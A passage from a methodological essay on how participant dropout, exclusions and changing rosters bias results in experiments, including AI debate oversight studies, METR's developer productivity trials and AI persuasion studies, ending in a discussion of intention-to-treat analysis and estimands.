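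Barber, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Fast or Slow*, give a simple example of how dropout can look like learning. Each year 21 people take up speculative trading, of whom one is skilled. The 20 unskilled traders lose one dollar each and quit after a year. The skilled trader earns a dollar a year for ten years. Once the number of traders levels off, ten of the 30 people trading at any time are skilled, compared with one of every 21 newcomers.

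A learning curve drawn from these numbers would show a large improvement. The average trader loses about 90 cents in her first year and earns a dollar in her second, but nobody has become better at trading. The average rises because unskilled traders quit after learning that they should.

Barber and colleagues studied day traders, who buy and sell the same stock within a day, using the complete transaction records of the Taiwan stock market from 1992 to 2006. More than 75% of the traders quit within two years, and poor performers were more likely to quit. This pattern inflates a learning curve, but the researchers tested whether people trade to learn their own ability and did not measure the inflation.

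Their results also suggest that the effect of losing on who stays may fade. Among traders with at least 50 days of experience, 95.3% of those who had lost money traded again in the next 12 months, compared with 96.4% of those who had made money. If judges behave similarly, most of the change in composition would happen in the first few sessions, and a rise in accuracy late in a study, among a stable group, would be better evidence of learning than an early rise. But traders may be a poor guide to paid annotators, some of whom might put up with a tedious task for three weeks and then leave.

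People who don't quit can be better than beginners on average and still mostly perform badly. Barber and colleagues, for example, estimate that 97% of day traders could expect to lose money, given their experience and past results.

### Players who stop playing

Online brain-training games allow a rough estimate of the size of the bias, because the platforms record every game and players stop whenever they like. In Memory Match, a game on the platform Lumosity, players have a minute to judge whether each card matches the one shown two cards earlier. The figures below compare players aged 51 to 60 who quit after 15 to 25 games with players of the same age who played at least 60. Scores are correct answers per game.

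| | Games 1–3 | Games 13–15 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit after 15–25 games | 38.4 | 44.4 | 6.0 |
| Played at least 60 games | 42.5 | 51.3 | 8.8 |
| Both groups together | 39.3 | 45.8 | 6.5 |

When some players quit, an ordinary learning curve compares everyone's first scores with the later scores of only those who kept playing. Here it would show a gain of 12 correct answers, from 39.3 to 51.3. Of these, 3.2 arise because the players who stayed had higher first scores than the full group, and 8.8 come from improvement among those who stayed. The players as a whole gained only about 6.5, so the learning curve would exaggerate their improvement by more than 80%.

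The split removes only part of this error, because the people who quit were also improving more slowly. The 8.8 points accurately describe the persistent players but are a poor guide to everyone else. This is a real example of the case in the middle row of this section's first table.

The gap between the groups grew from 4.1 to 6.9 as they played more games. Regression to the mean would have narrowed it, so luck in the first games probably does not explain the gap. Some of the growth may come from players who were losing interest shortly before they quit. The estimate is also rough because it leaves out everyone who stopped between 25 and 60 games, and the number of players with usable records differs between the two points.

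Dropout can also bias results in the opposite direction. In Ebb and Flow, a game about switching between two rules, players aged 21 to 30 who quit after 30 to 50 games started out better than those who played at least 100, with 60.3 correct answers compared with 57.8. The players who quit early were still ahead in games 28 to 30, and perhaps they quit because the game bored them.

### A study with a changing roster

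The 2023 debate study by Michael and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate the effects of practice from those of a change in judges when a project grows while it is running, although measuring learning was not its aim. Its 19 participants worked as both debaters and judges. Besides the student debaters, they included six members of the research team and a master's student with experience of Jewish legal argument.

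The roster of judges changed during the study, and the consultancies and AI debates began only in June and July, so the conditions differed in both who the judges were and how much practice they had. The difference between human debate and human consultancy could therefore include a composition change, a within-judge change and the real effect of the protocol.

In a simple test that treats all the sessions as independent, the advantage of human debate over human consultancy had a p-value of 0.04. The model that the researchers then used to allow for who was judging is a mixed-effects model, which combines effects that are the same for everyone with effects that vary from person to person. In words, it is:

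log-odds of a correct judgement = overall level + effect of the condition + this judge's general skill + this judge's extra skill in this condition

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The model estimates each judge's skill only partly from her own record. It also assumes that judges' skills follow a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. If a judge has an unusual score from only a few sessions, the model attributes much of it to luck and pulls her estimate towards the average, which is a reasonable guard against regression to the mean.

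Under this model the p-value for the debate advantage is slightly higher, at 0.0487. The table converts the published coefficients back into percentages. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from rounded figures.

| Condition | Sessions | Measured accuracy | Accuracy of a typical judge in the model | Judges one standard deviation below and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
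| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 86% | 79% and 90% |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 75% | 60% and 86% |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 79% | 60% and 90% |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 86% | 52% and 97% |

The gap between human debate and human consultancy is about 11 points for a typical judge, close to the 10 points in the raw figures. For differences in general skill to explain the whole gap, the people judging consultancies would have to be about one and a half standard deviations less skilled, on average, than those judging debates. That is unlikely in a pool of 19 people, even though some joined or left during the study.

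The model also suggests that judges differed less in debate than their raw scores imply. The two best judges were right in all their debates, but the model estimates that a judge one standard deviation above average would be right in 90%. In AI consultancies, by contrast, judges seem to have differed enormously, so accuracy depends heavily on who judged. By the covariance rule, a change in who judges could bias the results in this condition more than in any other. That estimate of the spread is uncertain because it rests on 76 sessions.

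### What the model leaves out

The model only partly adjusts for who judged. Because participants averaged only about 22 sessions each, it pulls the judges' estimates strongly towards the average, so part of any real difference in judges' skill between the conditions remains in the comparison. Giving each judge a separate baseline would remove all of that difference, but then only people who had judged both protocols would count towards the result. That would make the estimate less precise, and the result was already only just significant (p = 0.0487).

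It also has no term for the debaters, who came from the same changing pool. In 46% of the mistaken debate judgements, the debater arguing for the right answer had not used the evidence well. If a strong debater left in May, judges would have become less accurate without any change in their own skill.

More importantly, the model as printed omits experience, so it treats a judge's skill as the same in February and in August. It can adjust for a weaker judge replacing a stronger one, but not for the same judge getting better. Judges had good reason to improve, since they learned the correct answer after every debate, saw their average score on a leaderboard, and later attended regular feedback sessions on the debates that had gone wrong. The researchers gave immediate feedback so that judges would adjust their strategy.

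It is not clear which protocol this favoured. By June the participants had months of practice at reading arguments and spotting evasions, which should have helped them in consultancies and made debate's advantage look too small. But when the regular feedback sessions began, they were experienced with human debates and still learning how to handle consultants and AI debaters. A judge who had seen 30 debates and three consultancies might do better in debate because she had more practice at it, which would make the advantage look too large.

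The experts were learning too. The feedback sessions produced tips for judges, such as asking for evidence against the other answer, and for dishonest consultants, such as appearing to cooperate with a suspicious judge. Better consultants would lower accuracy in consultancy, counteracting the gains from better judges.

Adding the number of previous sessions to the model would be a start, ideally with separate counts for debates and consultancies. This would work poorly if human debates had mostly stopped by June, because experience and protocol would then be so closely correlated that their effects would be hard to separate. If enough human debates continued, comparing them with consultancies from the same months would be simpler and need fewer assumptions.

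The mix of questions can drift in the same way as the mix of judges, so the researchers also checked whether it had affected the result. If some stories were much easier than others, judgements about the same story should be more alike than judgements in general. They found this only for human consultancies, where the difference was tiny (a variance of 0.19 within stories against 0.20 overall). The check is reassuring but weak, because each story had only 1.5 to 3 sessions on average.

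Later experiments avoid some of these problems. In the main test by Khan and colleagues, every judge worked under every protocol during the same weeks, so neither a changing roster nor months of earlier practice with one protocol can explain the advantage the researchers found for debate.

Other researchers have replaced the human judges with language models, which do not quit and do not improve from one question to the next unless someone trains them. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about the 2023 study and the work that followed it, reports mixed results. With a judge model trained to be well calibrated, judgements became more accurate as the debaters got stronger, but only under debate. Researchers at DeepMind did not get positive results when they tried debate on a range of other tasks with weaker language models as judges. These experiments avoid attrition, but they cannot measure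 how much a person improves with practice.

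## When one arm loses different judges from the other

Researchers can avoid many of the problems of a changing roster by randomly assigning judges to separate arms and running the arms over the same weeks. Random assignment should make the judges in a debate arm and a consultancy arm alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured. Some chance differences will remain, but they shrink as the arms grow, and an ordinary confidence interval allows for them.

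The guarantee applies to the arms as the researchers formed them. By session 6, the judges' own decisions have helped to determine who is in each arm. The covariance rule then applies to each arm separately:

measured gap = real effect + bias in the debate arm − bias in the consultancy arm

The real effect is the difference between the arms that would have appeared if every judge had stayed. Dropout can bias the results in each arm. These biases cancel out in the comparison if they are equal. Otherwise, the difference between them remains, and recruiting more judges does not remove it.

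### Equal dropout, different judges

Suppose a study has two arms of 100 judges, each with 50 strong judges (80% accurate) and 50 weak ones (60%). Neither protocol affects accuracy, and no judge improves with practice. Each arm loses 40 judges by session 6.

| | Debate arm | Consultancy arm |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy in session 1 | 70% | 70% |
| Strong judges who stay | 45 | 15 |
| Weak judges who stay | 15 | 45 |
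| Share of judges lost | 40% | 40% |
| Average accuracy in session 6 | 75% | 65% |

The bias is +5 points in the debate arm and −5 points in the consultancy arm, so debate appears to be 10 points better. Khan and colleagues found an equally large advantage for debate, but this kind of bias could not have produced it in their design.

The same data would look even more persuasive if plotted by session. The debate arm would rise from 70% to 75% while the consultancy arm fell from 70% to 65%. A researcher might conclude that debate trains judges and consultancy wears them down.

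Weak judges may leave the debate arm because it is dispiriting to read a long debate and still pick the wrong side. Strong judges may leave the consultancy arm because they get bored with a consultant they have learned to see through. These are guesses, and a perfect reversal like the one in the table is unlikely. But even if the consultancy arm lost judges at random and kept 30 of each kind, it would stay at 70%, and debate would still appear five points better.

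Dropout rates are also often similar in both arms. *Attrition rates typically aren't that different for the control group*, a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, draws this conclusion from a review of field experiments in economics, where evaluators often worry that people who receive nothing from a programme will be harder to find again. Researchers will therefore often be able to report similar rates, whether or not the same kinds of people left.

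### Testing whether dropout rates differ

Researchers usually test whether the share of people lost differs significantly between arms. The analysis plan in *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a study of how TikTok shapes American views of China, is typical. The team will conclude that attrition is a problem, and present corrected results, only if the rates differ with p < 0.05.

In the example above, both arms lose 40 of 100 judges, so the test shows no difference (p = 1) and the 10-point error goes undetected. The test compares only how many judges left each arm, so it can't detect differences in which judges left.

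Testing whether dropout rates differ between arms is also a weak check in small studies. Suppose that each arm starts with 15 strong judges, who are right 80% of the time, and 15 weak judges, who are right 60% of the time. Nine judges then leave the debate arm and three leave the consultancy arm. An exact test gives p = 0.10, so the study would pass under the usual rule. But if all 12 leavers were weak, the remaining judges would average 74.3% in the debate arm and 71.1% in the consultancy arm, and dropout alone would have created debate's three-point advantage.

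In a very large study, a difference in dropout can be statistically significant and still barely bias the result. With 10,000 people in each arm, loss rates of 10% and 11% differ significantly (p = 0.02). Yet if the extra leavers were 20 points less accurate than everyone else, losing them would shift the accuracy gap between the arms by only about 0.2 points.

Economists have studied these tests more closely than AI researchers have. Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra (2022), in *Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments*, reviewed published experiments and found no consensus on how to test for attrition bias. They show that the most commonly used test, which compares dropout rates between arms, does not in general test whether the comparison between arms is valid. In an earlier version, they also show that it can raise false alarms too often when the comparison is valid. For example,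 if a server failure locked out a random 40% of one arm and a random 10% of the other, the study would fail the test even though the comparison was unbiased.

### Two studies with p = 0.064

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied persuasion, not oversight. They asked people in the UK whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, had most of them talk aloud with the language model GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, and then asked again. In one arm the model took no set position, and in two others it argued for opposite sides. People in the control arm instead recorded a short statement of their views.

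Of the 1,082 people who accepted the task, 870 passed a first attention check, and 29.2% of those were lost before the analysis, leaving 616. The researchers tested whether this loss differed across the four arms and got p = 0.064. They read this as no evidence of differential attrition and concluded that dropout was not systematically related to the arm.

If all four arms had the same underlying loss rate, differences at least this large would occur about six times in a hundred (p = 0.064). This is weak evidence that the rates differ, and it isn't evidence that they are the same.

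The published test statistic, F(3, 866) = 2.426, also allows a rough estimate of the differences in dropout between arms. If the arms began at about the same size, the highest dropout rate was 8 to 12 percentage points above the lowest. The "too far" arm probably had the highest, since it ended with 137 people, compared with 151 in the "not far enough" arm and 164 each in the control arm and the arm with no set position.

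The exact rates are unknown because the researchers do not give the number of people assigned to each arm. The arms cannot have started exactly equal, because an equal split of the 870 would mean losses of about 25%, 25%, 31% and 37%, which would give an F of about 3.7 and a p-value near 0.01. A CONSORT diagram with the number assigned to each arm would let readers calculate the exact rates.

The researchers' logs provide better evidence. Of the 254 people they lost, 107 never opened the web application and another 92 opened it but had no conversation, so an AI's arguments cannot have driven those 199 people away. The researchers attribute most of the loss to technical difficulties and consider it largely random.

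The technical explanation is plausible, but the loss still differs between arms. The study lost fourteen people because the AI received no response from them, which could not happen in the control arm. The researchers also asked some people to withdraw for saying too little to the AI. The three AI arms therefore kept only people whose equipment worked and who were willing to talk to a machine, while the control arm was not selected in this way.

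*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports the same p-value and handles it better. The paper tests whether a chatbot is less persuasive when people are warned that it may be trying to persuade them. Its second experiment lost 7.9% of participants after assignment in the arm with no warning, 10.3% in the arm with a general warning, and 11.6% in the arm with a warning that also named the side the chatbot would argue. The difference in loss between the last arm and the no-warning arm had p = 0.064.

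They called that result marginal, then repeated their combined analysis without that arm. The estimated reduction in persuasion fell only slightly, from 48.1% to 45.9%. This check doesn't cover the general-warning arm, where dropout was also higher than in the control arm, by 3.7 percentage points. Orchinik and Rand publish all three dropout rates, though, so a reader can estimate how much this could bias the result. If the extra people who left would have shifted their opinions by 20 points more than everyone else on the 100-point scale, including them would change that arm's average by about 0.7 points, compared with an estimated effect of 3.5.

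The same p-value therefore came from a gap of probably 8 to 12 points among four arms in one study and a gap of 3.7 points between two arms in the other. The size of the gap, with a confidence interval, is much more useful than the p-value. In the example with 30 judges per arm, the dropout rates differ by 20 points and the interval runs from about 0 to 40, which shows that the study could not rule out a very large difference.

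Longer studies with few participants are especially prone to mistaking a non-significant difference in dropout for no difference. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026), a 28-day study of an AI tool for changing people's behaviour, had two arms and two cohorts. The odds of dropping out were almost identical in the two arms (an odds ratio of 1.02), but 2.10 times as high in one cohort as in the other. For example, if 20% of one cohort dropped out, those odds would mean 34% of the other did. Because the p-value for this difference was above 0.05, the researchers concluded that cohort was not associated with dropout, but with so few people, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

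### What early scores add

Researchers can learn more by comparing the early scores of those who left with the early scores of those who stayed. In the example with two arms of 100 judges, the session 1 averages are:

| | Judges who stay | Judges who leave |
|---|---|---|
| Debate arm | 75% | 62.5% |
| Consultancy arm | 65% | 77.5% |
| Both arms together | 70% | 70% |

With 20 questions per judge, the 10-point gap between the two groups of stayers in the first two rows is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the bottom row, which pools the arms, shows no difference between stayers and leavers. A researcher who tested the dropout rates and then compared completers with dropouts across the whole study would find no problem with either check and still report a 10-point effect that does not exist.

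Ghanem and colleagues propose tests that use scores from before the experiment began. To check the comparison between arms, researchers compare stayers' scores across arms and leavers' scores across arms. For the result to describe everyone who started, stayers and leavers must also have similar scores.

A field experiment on a question-and-answer site shows this kind of check at work. In *Good Question!* (2026), the researchers gave some users positive feedback on their questions and lost track of many of the questions, mainly because they had been deleted. The loss was 32.8% in the control arm and 28.5% in the arm that got the most feedback. That gap of about four points looks modest, but unanswered questions were more likely to disappear. Among the questions that survived, 20.7% in the control arm had already had an answer at the start, compared with 13.8% in the arm with the most feedback.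 The users themselves looked alike across the arms on the characteristics measured beforehand, so a check of users alone would have missed the difference. (The researchers then calculated Lee bounds, which a later section explains, and their main results held.)

In the study by Frantzi and colleagues, the opinions recorded before the conversations are more reassuring than the test of dropout rates. Average starting opinions among the 616 people who remained did not differ significantly across the arms (p = 0.67), so the uneven loss does not seem to have removed many more feminists or sceptics from one arm than from another. It may still have removed more people who were hard to persuade from one arm, since two people with the same starting opinion can react differently to an argument.

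Researchers sometimes read too much into a comparison like this. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) reports a survey of staff at a state transport department before and after they tried AI tools. People who answered both surveys and people who answered only the first gave similar initial ratings, with average differences of 0.15 for usefulness (p = 0.31) and 0.11 for ease of use (p = 0.46). The researchers concluded that the dropout was largely random, but a non-significant difference cannot show that.

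The small gap in usefulness, a little under a quarter of a standard deviation, is a better reason not to worry. If judges' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points and 40% of them left, a gap of that size between stayers and leavers would bias the average by about one point.

Judges who never showed up have no session 1 scores, and the scores of those who did partly reflect the protocol they worked under. If debate helps weak judges more than strong ones, session 1 scores in the two arms measure different things. A short test before assignment, with the same kind of question and no expert to help, keeps the protocol from affecting the scores. Regression to the mean can also distort the comparison if judges drop out because of their scores.

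### METR's developers and the work they would not do without AI

The clearest example of participants leaving because of the condition they were in comes from a study of productivity, not oversight. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, was comparing how quickly software developers work with and without AI. METR is unusually frank about what went wrong.

The developers worked on their own open-source projects. Before starting a task, each developer submitted a description of it, and METR then randomly marked the task as "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". The developers recorded how long each task took.

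In METR's first study, with data from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. METR began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first, working on over 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. The table shows the change in task time when AI was allowed, so a negative figure means that developers were faster with AI.

| Study | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
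|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | All | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025 | 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025 | 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. METR considers the data only very weak evidence for how much faster developers have become, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer described avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. (The 30% to 50% is a share of developers. The share of tasks they held back is unknown, and could be much smaller.)

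Other losses came after assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if METR had marked it "AI disallowed", and one finished none of those tasks.

METR thinks these losses make AI look less useful than it is, so it regards its estimates as a likely lower bound on the true speedup. The developers who stayed away had the highest expectations of AI, and developers withheld the tasks where they expected AI to save the most time. The unfinished tasks probably push the result in the same direction. If developers abandon the tasks that would be slowest by hand, the remaining "AI disallowed" tasks take less time on average, and AI appears to save less.

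The developer who finished no "AI disallowed" tasks is a harder case, because all her finished tasks count on the AI side and she has none without AI to compare them with. Whether this makes AI look better or worse depends on how fast she is compared with the other developers, after allowing for the difficulty of her tasks.

METR also thinks the bias is limited, because the refusals seem to affect only a minority of developers and tasks and, by the earlier rule, losing a smaller share produces a smaller bias. If a fifth of the new developers' tasks were missing and AI would have halved the time for each, the speedup over all their tasks would be about 13% instead of 4%. That is a large correction, but AI would still save far less than half of the developers' time. This reasoning limits only the bias in the average, though. METR points out that it is probably missing the most active users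 of AI, who may be the people of most interest.

A weakness of this argument is that it relies on developers knowing which tasks AI will speed up, and METR warns that developers' estimates of their own speedup can be quite unreliable. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used METR's released data for a rough test of this. Before assignment, the developers had estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. The speedup was 6% over all tasks, 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

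So the developers' expectations do seem somewhat informative, though less than the developers might think. TFD, who writes under a pseudonym, tried other thresholds but chose one hour because it gave larger differences, and did not calculate the uncertainty. TFD estimated an overall speedup of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing developers resembled the one with the greatest speedup (25%). This estimate is deliberately generous, and TFD does not present it as a best guess.

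The returning developers also raise the problem from the previous section. The 19% slowdown with AI was measured across everyone in the first study, while the 18% speedup was measured only among the ten who came back, so the two figures don't show that the same people went from slower to faster. METR has released the data from both studies, so anyone can compare those ten with their own earlier results.

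### When researchers randomise tasks instead of people

METR randomised tasks, so each developer worked both with and without AI, and Khan and colleagues had every judge work under every protocol. This design protects against the problem in the example of two arms of 100. When a strong judge leaves, the debate and consultancy results both lose her accuracy, so her departure does not favour either protocol, as long as her debates and consultancies were mixed together. If she did all her consultancies first, the study would keep those and lose only her debates.

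A judge who works under both protocols can compare them, and may avoid the one she dislikes. Suppose a judge has ten debates and ten consultancies to complete, and each set has five easy questions and five hard ones. Under either protocol, she is right on 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, for an average of 75%. If she finishes every debate but skips the hard consultancies, her accuracy is 75% in debate and 90% in consultancy. Consultancy then appears 15 points better than debate, even though she attended every session and no judge left the study.

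Oversight researchers usually choose the questions themselves, so judges cannot withhold tasks in advance as METR's developers did. But judges can still skip a task once they see which protocol it uses, so researchers should count unfinished tasks separately for each protocol, as well as the judges who leave.

In the main test by Khan and colleagues, the 34 missing judgements hardly matter to the overall average, as an earlier section showed. But suppose the judgements were divided equally among the four protocols and all 34 missing ones came from the same protocol. That protocol would have lost about 14% of its judgements. If those would have been 20 points less accurate than the rest, its average would be nearly three points too high. There is no sign that this happened, and three points would not explain a 10-point gap, but the total number missing is not enough to rule it out.

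METR considered randomising developers instead, so each would work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Nobody would then have a reason to hold back particular tasks. However, METR expects that more developers would refuse to take part or leave, and that the large differences between developers would make an effect harder to detect. It is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and a return to fixed tasks that the researchers choose.

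Moving away from experiments would not remove the problem. METR (2026) warns in the notes to a May 2026 survey of AI use that data from everyday use also typically suffer from selection effects, and it describes surveys as a flawed but useful addition to other evidence.

### Exclusions after assignment

The same exclusion rule can remove more people from one arm than from another. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually clear case because the team noticed the problem and ran the experiment again. They were testing whether people who have had help from AI do worse, and give up sooner, once the help is gone. (This is a different team from the one led by Liu that tested rhetorical tricks in debates.)

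In the first experiment, 354 people solved fraction problems in a single session. The researchers randomly assigned 191 of them to solve the first 12 problems with a sidebar containing the language model GPT-5, which already had the answers. The other 163 worked alone. Everyone then solved three more problems without help. The AI group got 57% of these right, compared with 74% for the control group.

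The researchers had excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who could not do basic fractions. But a person who cannot do fractions can easily solve three problems by asking GPT-5 for the answers. The rule removed 6 of the 191 people in the AI arm (3%) and 43 of the 163 in the control arm (26%), so the AI arm kept nearly all of its weakest members while the control arm lost many.

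The exclusions could account for the entire result. If the excluded people had all failed the three final problems, the average for everyone assigned would be 55% in the AI arm and 54% in the control arm. Some of them would probably have got a few right, and some may have been excluded only for failing the attention check, so the real gap may be larger than zero. Still, the 17-point difference is very weak evidence about the effect of AI. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions may have inflated it.

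The usual test on loss rates would have detected the problem in this case, since 3% and 26% are far apart even for a study of this size. The test can catch a gross failure like this one, but it cannot establish that a comparison is sound.

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 667 people and gave everyone three easy problems before either group had any help. They excluded those who solved none of the three or failed an attention check. Participants learned which arm they were in only after these problems, so the arm could not affect who passed them. This time the exclusion rates were almost equal, at 11.7% in the AI arm and 12.9% in the control arm. On the final problems, the AI arm scored 71% and the control arm 77% (p = 0.019).

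The gap between the two groups' scores shrank from 17 points in the first experiment to 6 in the second. The control group scored about the same as before, but the AI group did much better, as one would expect if the new exclusion rule had removed its weakest members. The researchers made other changes too, such as giving the control group a sidebar with worked examples, so the exclusions may not explain all of the change. The AI group was more likely to skip the final problems in both experiments, but in the second the difference was small and not statistically significant.

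The researchers then repeated the analysis with only the people who had solved all three easy problems. The AI arm scored 78% and the control arm 85% (p = 0.03). The appendix's counts for this check are inconsistent. Excluding 207 of the 349 people in the AI arm and 173 of the 318 in the control arm leaves 142 and 145, but the appendix gives the final numbers as 143 and 140.

This may just be an error in the text. If five people really are missing from the control arm, and they got none of the final problems right, that arm's average would fall from 85% to 82%. The gap would then be about four points and probably no longer statistically significant. The second experiment's main result does not depend on these counts, and its own numbers are consistent.

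A third experiment, on reading comprehension, again excluded people based on a test they took before getting any help. That left 85 people in the AI arm and 83 in the control arm, and the AI arm did worse on the final questions (76% against 89%). As a further check, the researchers removed the two lowest scorers from the AI arm to equalize the group sizes, and the gap narrowed only slightly, to 11 points.

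Equal final numbers are the wrong target, although removing the AI arm's worst performers does make the test harder to pass. The researchers assigned 104 people to the AI arm and 97 to the control arm, so the AI arm had already lost a larger share before the removal, 18% against 14%. Two arms of 83 can still contain quite different people, as the two arms of 60 did in the example at the start of this section.

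## Intention to treat and the choice of what to estimate

Medical researchers have long had to deal with trial arms that lose different kinds of people. They usually respond with an intention-to-treat analysis, which includes everyone who was randomly assigned and counts each person in their assigned arm, whatever they did afterwards. A judge assigned to debate still counts as a debate judge if she skips half the sessions, skims the transcripts, or spends an afternoon judging consultancies because of a scheduling mistake. The name comes from drug trials, where researchers group patients by the treatment they intended to give them.

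### The argument for comparing people as assigned

Random assignment makes the arms alike on average, but only at the moment of assignment, because the protocol can influence what judges do afterwards. Selecting judges by their later behaviour, such as by keeping only those who attended every session, can therefore make the arms differ on average.

The assignment list does not have this problem, because the researchers made the list before either protocol could affect anyone. Grouping judges by the list keeps the arms as alike as random assignment made them. If accuracy then differs by more than chance would explain, the assignment caused the difference.

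That conclusion also requires a result for everyone on the list. If some results are missing, researchers can only compare the people who stayed, and the conclusion no longer follows.

Even when every result is available, an intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of being assigned to a protocol, which can differ from the effect of using it. For example, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a University of Maryland trial that compared 2,379 undergraduates with and without access to an AI tutor built into their courses. Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. But only about 15% of the students with access used the tutor, according to Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026).

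If the whole effect came from the students who used the tutor, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations, which is not believable. Perhaps the tutor changed the course for everyone. The researchers found signs, for example, that students went to office hours less. Chance may also have inflated the estimate, which was 0.29 across all courses, with a p-value reported only as below 0.10. The comparison helps a university decide whether to offer the tutor, but it does not show how the tutor affects a student who uses it.

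### Skipped sessions and missing results

Suppose one judge attends sessions 1 and 2, skips the next three and comes back for the final test in session 6. Her assigned arm and her final score are both known, so an intention-to-treat analysis includes her. If skipping sessions made her less accurate, the lost accuracy is part of the effect of her assignment.

Another judge attends sessions 1 and 2 and never returns. Researchers know her arm, but she has no final score, and no rule for grouping judges can supply one. They can include her only by adding an assumption, for instance that she would have scored as well as the judges who stayed, or as well as she did in session 1.

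People often expect intention-to-treat analysis to solve both problems, partly because the term has no agreed meaning when results are missing. *Intention-to-treat analyses and missing outcome data*, a tutorial for trial reviewers, splits the term into two principles, which are to analyse participants in the groups they were assigned to and to measure the outcome for everyone. *Addressing Dichotomous Data for Participants Excluded from Trial Analysis* reserves the term for the first principle and treats missing data as a separate issue. *Inconsistent Definitions for Intention-To-Treat in Relation to Missing Outcome Data*, a review of the methods literature, reports that in surveys of published trials, up to 75% of those that claimed an intention-to-treat analysis were missing some outcomes.

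The protocol for *TaILOR*, a trial of follow-up care for people with inflammatory arthritis, specifies an intention-to-treat analysis of "participants with available outcome data in their randomised groups". This is a reasonable starting point, and the protocol plans further checks if much of the data is missing or if the arms lose different amounts. But for the 100 judges, this analysis would give 75% in session 6, the average of the judges who stayed. In the two-arm example, where the stronger judges stayed in debate and the weaker ones stayed in consultancy, it would reproduce the full false gap of 10 points.

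Filling in missing scores lets the analysis include everyone, but the result depends on the assumption used to fill them in. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to the reporting checklist, warns that filling in results does not guarantee an unbiased result unless strong assumptions hold. White (2011), in *Strategies for handling missing data in randomised trials*, points out that every analysis of incomplete data makes untestable assumptions.

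An experiment on conspiracy beliefs shows what such an assumption looks like. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), 32 people dropped out of the arm in which an AI tried to talk them out of a belief. Three dropped out of an arm with a conversation on an irrelevant topic, and none left an arm that received a list of information. The researchers kept the 35 in the main analysis by setting their final beliefs equal to their initial ones. In other words, they assumed that the conversation would have had no effect on the people who left. (They also calculated how much worse the result could be, a method that belongs to the next section.)

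In an oversight study, the equivalent would be to give each absent judge her session 1 score. With the 100 judges, this gives the correct 70%, but only because nobody in the example learns or tires. The general method is called carrying the last observation forward. White considers it easy to apply and rarely justified.

### Keeping only the judges who did as planned

A per-protocol analysis includes only people who followed the study plan closely enough, such as judges who attended at least five of six sessions. ("Protocol" here means the study plan, not an oversight protocol.) A completers-only analysis is the strictest version. An as-treated analysis regroups people by what they actually did.

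Grouping participants by the protocol they used can create an apparent effect even if everyone takes the final test. Suppose a debate arm and a consultancy arm each start with 50 strong judges and 50 weak ones, and neither protocol affects accuracy. In the debate arm, 35 weak judges and 5 strong ones find the transcripts too long, and the researchers let them judge consultancies instead. If the researchers compare the arms as assigned, both score 70%. If they group judges by the protocol they used, the 60 who judged debates score 75% and the 140 who judged consultancies score about 68%.

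Researchers understandably want these analyses because an intention-to-treat analysis can make a useful protocol look weak when many judges skip their sessions. Suppose practice with debates raises accuracy by 10 points for the 60% of judges who attend and does nothing for the rest. If everyone takes the final test, the arm's average gain is only 6 points.

In a study that tries to show that a new protocol is better, this dilution makes the conclusions cautious, which many researchers accept. It is a problem when they want to show that a cheap protocol is about as good as an expensive one. If they had decided in advance that a difference below 7 points does not matter, they would conclude that the practice sessions can be dropped, although those sessions add 10 points for anyone who attends.

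Dropping the 40% does not reliably recover the 10 points, because the judges who attended may differ from those in the other arm in more than attendance. *Allowing for missing outcome data and incomplete uptake of randomised interventions* notes that the intention-to-treat principle also offers no way to estimate what better uptake would have achieved. Researchers have to define that quantity before they can estimate it.

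### Five ways to count someone who stops

A study's estimand is the quantity it sets out to estimate. The most influential guidance on choosing one is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (E9(R1), 2019) from ICH, the council through which drug regulators and pharmaceutical companies agree on common guidelines. An estimand specifies the treatments to compare, the population, the outcome for each person, and the summary used to compare the groups, such as a difference in averages. It must also define how to count people whose treatment does not go as planned.

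An intercurrent event, as ICH defines it, happens after treatment starts and changes what a measurement means or whether it can exist. Stopping the treatment is one example. Withdrawing from the study only means that the researchers fail to collect a measurement, so it is not in itself an intercurrent event. In oversight studies, stopping treatment and withdrawing usually happen together, because a judge who stops judging debates also stops answering emails. But researchers can separate them by paying her to come back for one final test.

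ICH describes five strategies for intercurrent events. The table applies each of them to a judge who stops attending.

| Strategy | How the study counts her | Question in an oversight study |
|---|---|---|
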